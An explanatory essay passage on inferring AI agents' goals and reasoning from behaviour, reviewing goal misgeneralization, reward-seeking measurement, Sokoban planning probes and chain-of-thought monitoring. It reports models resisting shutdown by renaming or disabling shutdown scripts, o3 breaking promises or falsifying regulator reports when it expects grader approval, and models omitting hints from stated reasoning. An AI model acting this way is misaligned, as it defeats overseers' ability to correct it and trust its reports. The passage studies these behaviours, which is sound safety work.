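The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that estimates state values rated positions just before the wall highest, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The value estimates therefore suggested a different goal from the actions, and neither goal was the coin. This is a serious problem for summaries that use an agent's values to explain its aims, because the highest-valued moments would have suggested that this agent was trying to reach the wall.

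Agents trained on the same task can also learn different goals, so the task alone can't settle which goal an agent learned. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for colour, but found that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, could produce an agent that preferred shape.

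Early experiments suggested that small changes to training could remedy the problem. In the original *CoinRun* experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Later work found that the necessary share depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three simple grid games, mixing in levels where the intended goal and a substitute goal required different behaviour. With standard training, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the substitute until about 10% of the levels were of this kind. In the third game, about 1% was enough.

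Training may fail to remove a substitute goal if the levels where it diverges from the intended goal are rare. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point and the two goals diverge in a share α of levels. An agent that pursues the substitute then loses at most α points per level on average, so training that stops within ε of the best possible average score can still produce such an agent whenever α is no larger than ε. For the same reason, an evaluator can't rely on a high average score to tell which goal the agent pursues.

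Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by repeatedly training on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, since an agent with the wrong goal does badly where that goal and the intended one diverge. The method usually made agents more robust, but it has to estimate the best possible score. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, poor estimates made one version do worse than ordinary training.

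Language-model agents can have similar hidden tendencies. In a grid game from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always succeeded when it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. But objects that only looked like goals influenced its behaviour even when they earned no reward. The paper suggests that the model may associate keys with progress in games. A record of the agent succeeding every time with the door would not have revealed this tendency.

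### Making the candidate goals diverge

The best reply to the pessimistic view is that an evaluator can change the environment and record what the agent does. Moving the coin distinguishes the goal "get the coin" from "go right", and opening the wall distinguishes "go right" from "reach the wall". This is the same principle as choosing driving examples that rule out wrong reward functions, except that the evaluator doesn't know the agent's goal in advance.

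Armstrong and colleagues, two of them at the company Aligned AI, built this idea into an agent. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate reward functions that agreed on the training levels. A person could then choose between two images, each showing what one candidate counted as success. After that single choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The company was testing its own unpublished algorithm on one game, but the result shows how informative a single moment can be when the candidate reward functions score it differently.

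Goals are harder to separate in a language model, because the important difference may lie in what the model believes about its situation. Language models learn partly from a grader, an automated process that scores their answers in training. A model that does what users want will behave identically to one that does what the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what users want. An evaluator could tell the model that the grader rewards something else, but the model might not believe this, or might recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

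Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the model's beliefs through further training instead. For a harmless choice between two styles of Python code, list comprehensions and for-loops, the method works as follows:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate them.
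2. Write a matching set in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The measure is

grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions − rate when users want them

A model that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users scores −100. A model with a fixed habit of writing comprehensions scores 0, because it writes them equally often in both copies.

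The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences. If they said only that the grader liked comprehensions, a model that wanted to please users might conclude that users liked them too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and started using them.

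The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time, but on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the measure may also be somewhat biased towards the grader. The method also detected a change in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On comprehensions, that model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second cheating model, the gap rose much less, from 2 to 15 points.

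The researchers then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader's influence generally grew during the run, though the evidence was mixed on some tasks. The model's behaviour in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so it is unlikely that the model had just become more responsive to authority in general.

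The most worrying results concerned honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
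|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before the documents. Nobody could have told from that behaviour alone whether it cared little about promises or broke them because it expected the grader to approve. The 9% shows that its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The gap was also small for the early version and large for the late version in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

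### Ambiguities that survive

These tests are good evidence against a fixed habit, and against the idea that the model follows the grader only because it thinks users agree. But they can compare only the parties that the researchers thought to include. Højmark and colleagues note that something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does. Similarly, the *CoinRun* agent's passing through the wall ruled out one explanation of its behaviour, but other goals could also have sent it to the right.

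The method also draws conclusions about the original model from a copy trained on millions of words of fictional documents about graders. That training may have changed more than the intended belief. A small gap is especially hard to interpret, because the model may be indifferent to the grader or may have failed to recall the documents during the task. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. A more capable model might also notice that the belief was planted.

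Finally, the tests don't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. Approval might be a goal in itself, or a way to avoid retraining that would interfere with some other goal. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, a user asked a model for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Either motive would produce that answer. The two motives should lead to different behaviour if the model believes the grader can no longer affect its future. An evaluator could try to instil that belief in one copy of the model and the opposite belief in another. If the model sought approval only to avoid retraining, the first copy should stop seeking it. The researchers report no such test.

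## Whether behaviour can reveal how an agent reasons

Someone who knew exactly what the courier robot was trying to achieve might still not know how it decides where to turn. It could use a lookup table that lists an action for every state, such as keeping left at a doorway. Or it could plan, by predicting where each action would lead and choosing the one with the best outcome. If the table's entries match the planner's choices in every state, the two designs will produce identical logs in every building.

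Bayes' rule shows how little an observer can learn from such a log:

P(planner | log) / P(table | log) = [P(planner) / P(table)] × [P(log | planner) / P(log | table)]

Both designs are equally likely to produce any given log, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer's odds never change, however long the log is. The difference between the designs doesn't matter for prediction, just as it doesn't for two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour everywhere.

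Real agents that reason differently rarely behave identically, so their behaviour gives some evidence of how they reason. A robot that plans three moves ahead will fall into traps that take four moves to close, while a robot that looks up its moves in a table will fail wherever an entry is wrong or missing. Extra time to think can improve a plan, but it won't correct the table. If someone builds a wall across the corridor, a planner may find a way round it at the first attempt. If a planning robot would manage this 90% of the time and a robot relying on habit 10%, a single success multiplies the odds in favour of planning by nine.

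### Signs of planning in Sokoban

Researchers have studied this question closely in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a neural network to play the game without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move (each pass is a "tick"). Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. They chose to judge planning by what an agent does, whatever happens inside it. A planner, they argued, should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time to think. Their network did all of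 this:

- It solved 99% of new levels after a billion training steps. The next best design, a large network of a standard type, solved 96%.
- When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version, with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points.
- On levels with seven boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the smaller version.
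- When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, its performance improved by about 5%. A simpler network showed no such improvement.

These results rule out a literal lookup table, which would store a move for every position. Four boxes, four targets and an agent can be arranged on an open eight-by-eight grid in about 24 trillion ways, and different wall layouts add more. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later network of the same design has only 1.29 million adjustable parameters.

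The improvement after waiting is especially informative because the picture on the screen doesn't change while the agent stands still. A system that chose its move from the current picture alone would make the same choice after the wait. But a set of learned rules of thumb might also need several ticks to reach an answer, so the improvement doesn't prove that the network plans. An ordinary log wouldn't have shown the improvement, because the researchers had to run the agent and make it wait.

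### Reading the plan from the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of a network of the same design, which solved 97.3% of new levels. They would count the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They used linear probes to search for plans. These are the same kind of simple classifier that Zheng and colleagues used to locate errors in transcripts. For every square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto that square again, and from which side. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer.

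The researchers scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. In the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. A probe given the same square of the game board instead of the activations scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. This comparison is uneven because one square of the board reveals almost nothing about where a box will go. But the difference was still large when both probes were given a three-by-three patch, with scores of 0.93 to 0.94 from the activations and 0.40 to 0.42 from the board.

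Bush and colleagues then watched plans form by making the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those ticks. In one hand-made level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor to a target by a short route, but the box would have blocked the corridor and left the agent unable to get behind it. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced the short one. The game's log contains only the agent's moves, so the abandoned plan would not appear in it.

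A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. At every step, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the direction that starts the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, for patterns from trained and untrained probes.

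| Layer altered | Agent's route: real patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: real patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it. The real patterns worked much more often, which is good evidence that the plans guide the agent's moves.

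The agent's behaviour was already evidence that the network computes something useful over time and doesn't just recall memorised levels. The probes and interventions showed that it computes routes, which it revises before moving and then follows. They also showed that it stores a route more like a map with arrows on the squares than a list of moves such as left, left, up. When Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead, these did only slightly better than probes that were given the board. Two agents could store the same plan in these two ways and behave identically.

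### Why the agent walks in circles

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues argue that the circles give the network time to improve its plan, but someone watching clips might reasonably conclude that the agent is lost.

Much of the researchers' evidence comes from behaviour. Most of the agent's circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced circles with the same number of waiting steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more.

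The probes added direct evidence about the plan. The plan for the boxes had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at similar points in other games when the agent wasn't circling. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 otherwise. These are averages, so some circles may still be accidents.

Researchers with full access to the network still couldn't settle every question about how it reasons. Bush and colleagues think its algorithm resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan in the network but no sign that it holds several plans at once and compares their values, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in that sense.

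*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how the network's weights build a plan. Some weights extend a route one square at a time from the boxes and targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps. Stronger routes also suppress weaker ones, so partial routes compete, though whether their strength counts as an estimate of their value is partly a matter of definition.

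The researchers found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, which are grids of activations covering the board, hold these routes. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level. Watching clips of the agent would not have led them to that change. But Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on all three studies of the network's internals, so they aren't fully independent. The network is also tiny compared with a language model.

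Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio's early paper on interestingness elements uses "introspection" in its title to mean analysing statistics from the agent's experience, such as visit counts and Q-values, rather than looking inside the agent. Their later toolkit, IxDRL, examines the outputs of the agent's neural networks but not the activations inside them. Bush and colleagues grouped Sequeira and Gervasio's work with methods that explain agents through examples, and decided against such methods because they don't study a model's internals. Visit counts could reveal that the Sokoban agent walks in circles, but not that its plan is unfinished.

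### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer or act. If this text accurately described how the model reached its decision, anyone could learn how the model reasons by reading it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model, and challenges that assumption.

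*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for written reasoning. The text is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if changing the text would change the answer. Suppose a language model chooses the courier robot's route and is told in its prompt that the manager likes the robot to pass the front desk. The model writes that the left-hand route is shorter, then chooses it. The text may be sufficient, but it is incomplete if the manager's preference affected the choice. If the model would have chosen that route whatever it wrote, the text isn't necessary.

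Researchers often test the completeness of a model's stated reasoning by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the reasoning ought to mention it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried this on 12 models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer in the question's metadata. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of their cases. Young cites a 2025 study that found lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

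A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a log that keeps only the answers loses most of this evidence. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, though they may also leave it out because answers are shorter. The exact rates are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

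*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether the written steps in a model's reasoning are necessary by removing one at a time and checking whether the answer changes. On tests of sentiment and mathematics, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but 24% on medical questions. A model may be able to fill in a missing step from the others, as the courier robot could learn about doorways from either of two clusters of crashes, so a low figure doesn't prove that the written reasoning played no part in the answer.

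### When the task requires writing

Written reasoning seems to matter more when the question is hard. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to read the developing answer from the activations of two large models. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. When the researchers used the probes to stop the models early, they cut up to 80% of the text on these questions with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions they cut at most 30%, which suggests that the models were still working out the answer.

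Boppana and colleagues also found that the text changed course, such as by going back to correct an earlier step, almost only in responses where the probes showed large shifts in the model's belief. These moments therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into the reasoning and measures their effect on what follows, also links the role of the text to task difficulty.

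METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes this difference between easy and hard tasks central to its case for reading transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares written reasoning to a scratchpad. A model can leave out a thought it doesn't need to write down, but if it can't do a task without the scratchpad, some of the work has to appear there. Planning a complicated act of sabotage may well be such a task.

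METR gave models mathematics questions they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. If a model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation or contained a riddle. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing, METR found only three in which the text may have left out both the clue and the steps for working it out.

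METR's standard for these runs was lenient. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, METR counts the text as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though the dream is invented. Under a stricter standard requiring the model to admit using the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues.

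Even so, the written reasoning was usually enough to tell that a model had used a clue. METR gave another model, o3, the question and the reasoning but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first model had used one. It recognised 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the others. Monitoring may be harder in practice. These models couldn't solve the questions without the clues, so a correct answer without valid working would look suspicious. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may have led them to mention the clues more often. As models improve, they may also be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

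### Which written steps matter

A reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered even when the reasoning as a whole did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, s is the text so far, a is the next step of reasoning, and the reward is 1 if the model ends with the same answer as in the original run and 0 if it doesn't. Du and colleagues estimated the two values by having the model continue from each point 50 times.

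In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The probability of its eventual answer didn't change when it questioned the setup of the problem, but rose from about 52% to 94% when it later questioned the coordinates of a particular point. The two passages look equally important on the page. Language models picked out the important steps from the text better than a simple baseline did, but scored well below the best possible given the noise in the estimates. Training a model for this task helped a lot with wrong answers but much less with right ones.

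A low advantage doesn't mean that the model could have skipped the step. Before someone who always multiplies correctly writes anything, they are already almost certain to end up with the right answer. No line of the working raises that probability much, but they may still need every line. This weakens one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. When they switched on a small model's thinking mode, the share of responses that were likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write, but it may instead have become more reliable at solving them in writing.

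### Testing an apparent motive

A transcript can suggest a motive that the agent may not have. In a test by Palisade Research, models solving a series of mathematics problems learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which looks like self-preservation.

In 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test and varied the instructions. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 1,000 runs of each version.

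| Version of the test | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instructions that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, but shutdown means that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No stated priority, but shutdown comes after the mathematics is finished | 100% |

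When the model had been told to comply but didn't, it sometimes just looked through the files. At other times it tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it. In its reasoning, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress. This suggested an explanation, which the researchers tested by changing the instructions. If self-preservation had been the main cause, the threat of replacement should have increased the model's resistance, and finishing the mathematics shouldn't have removed it. The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions were a better explanation. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when the instructions gave shutdown priority.

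The experiment doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override. Even full compliance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, and some resistance remained. In the DeepMind researchers' version of the test, Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs, so the results depend heavily on wording. Gemini may also have doubted that the shutdown was real. In a third of the runs where it had no warning and failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

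Like the method that traces an agent's action to sentences in its transcript, this experiment shows which inputs affected the behaviour, but not the computation that led from those inputs to it. The experiment supports the explanation that the model resists shutdown to finish its work, which is only partly reassuring. Such a model may not value survival for its own sake, but it will have a reason to resist whenever a shutdown would interrupt a task and its instructions don't make clear which takes priority.
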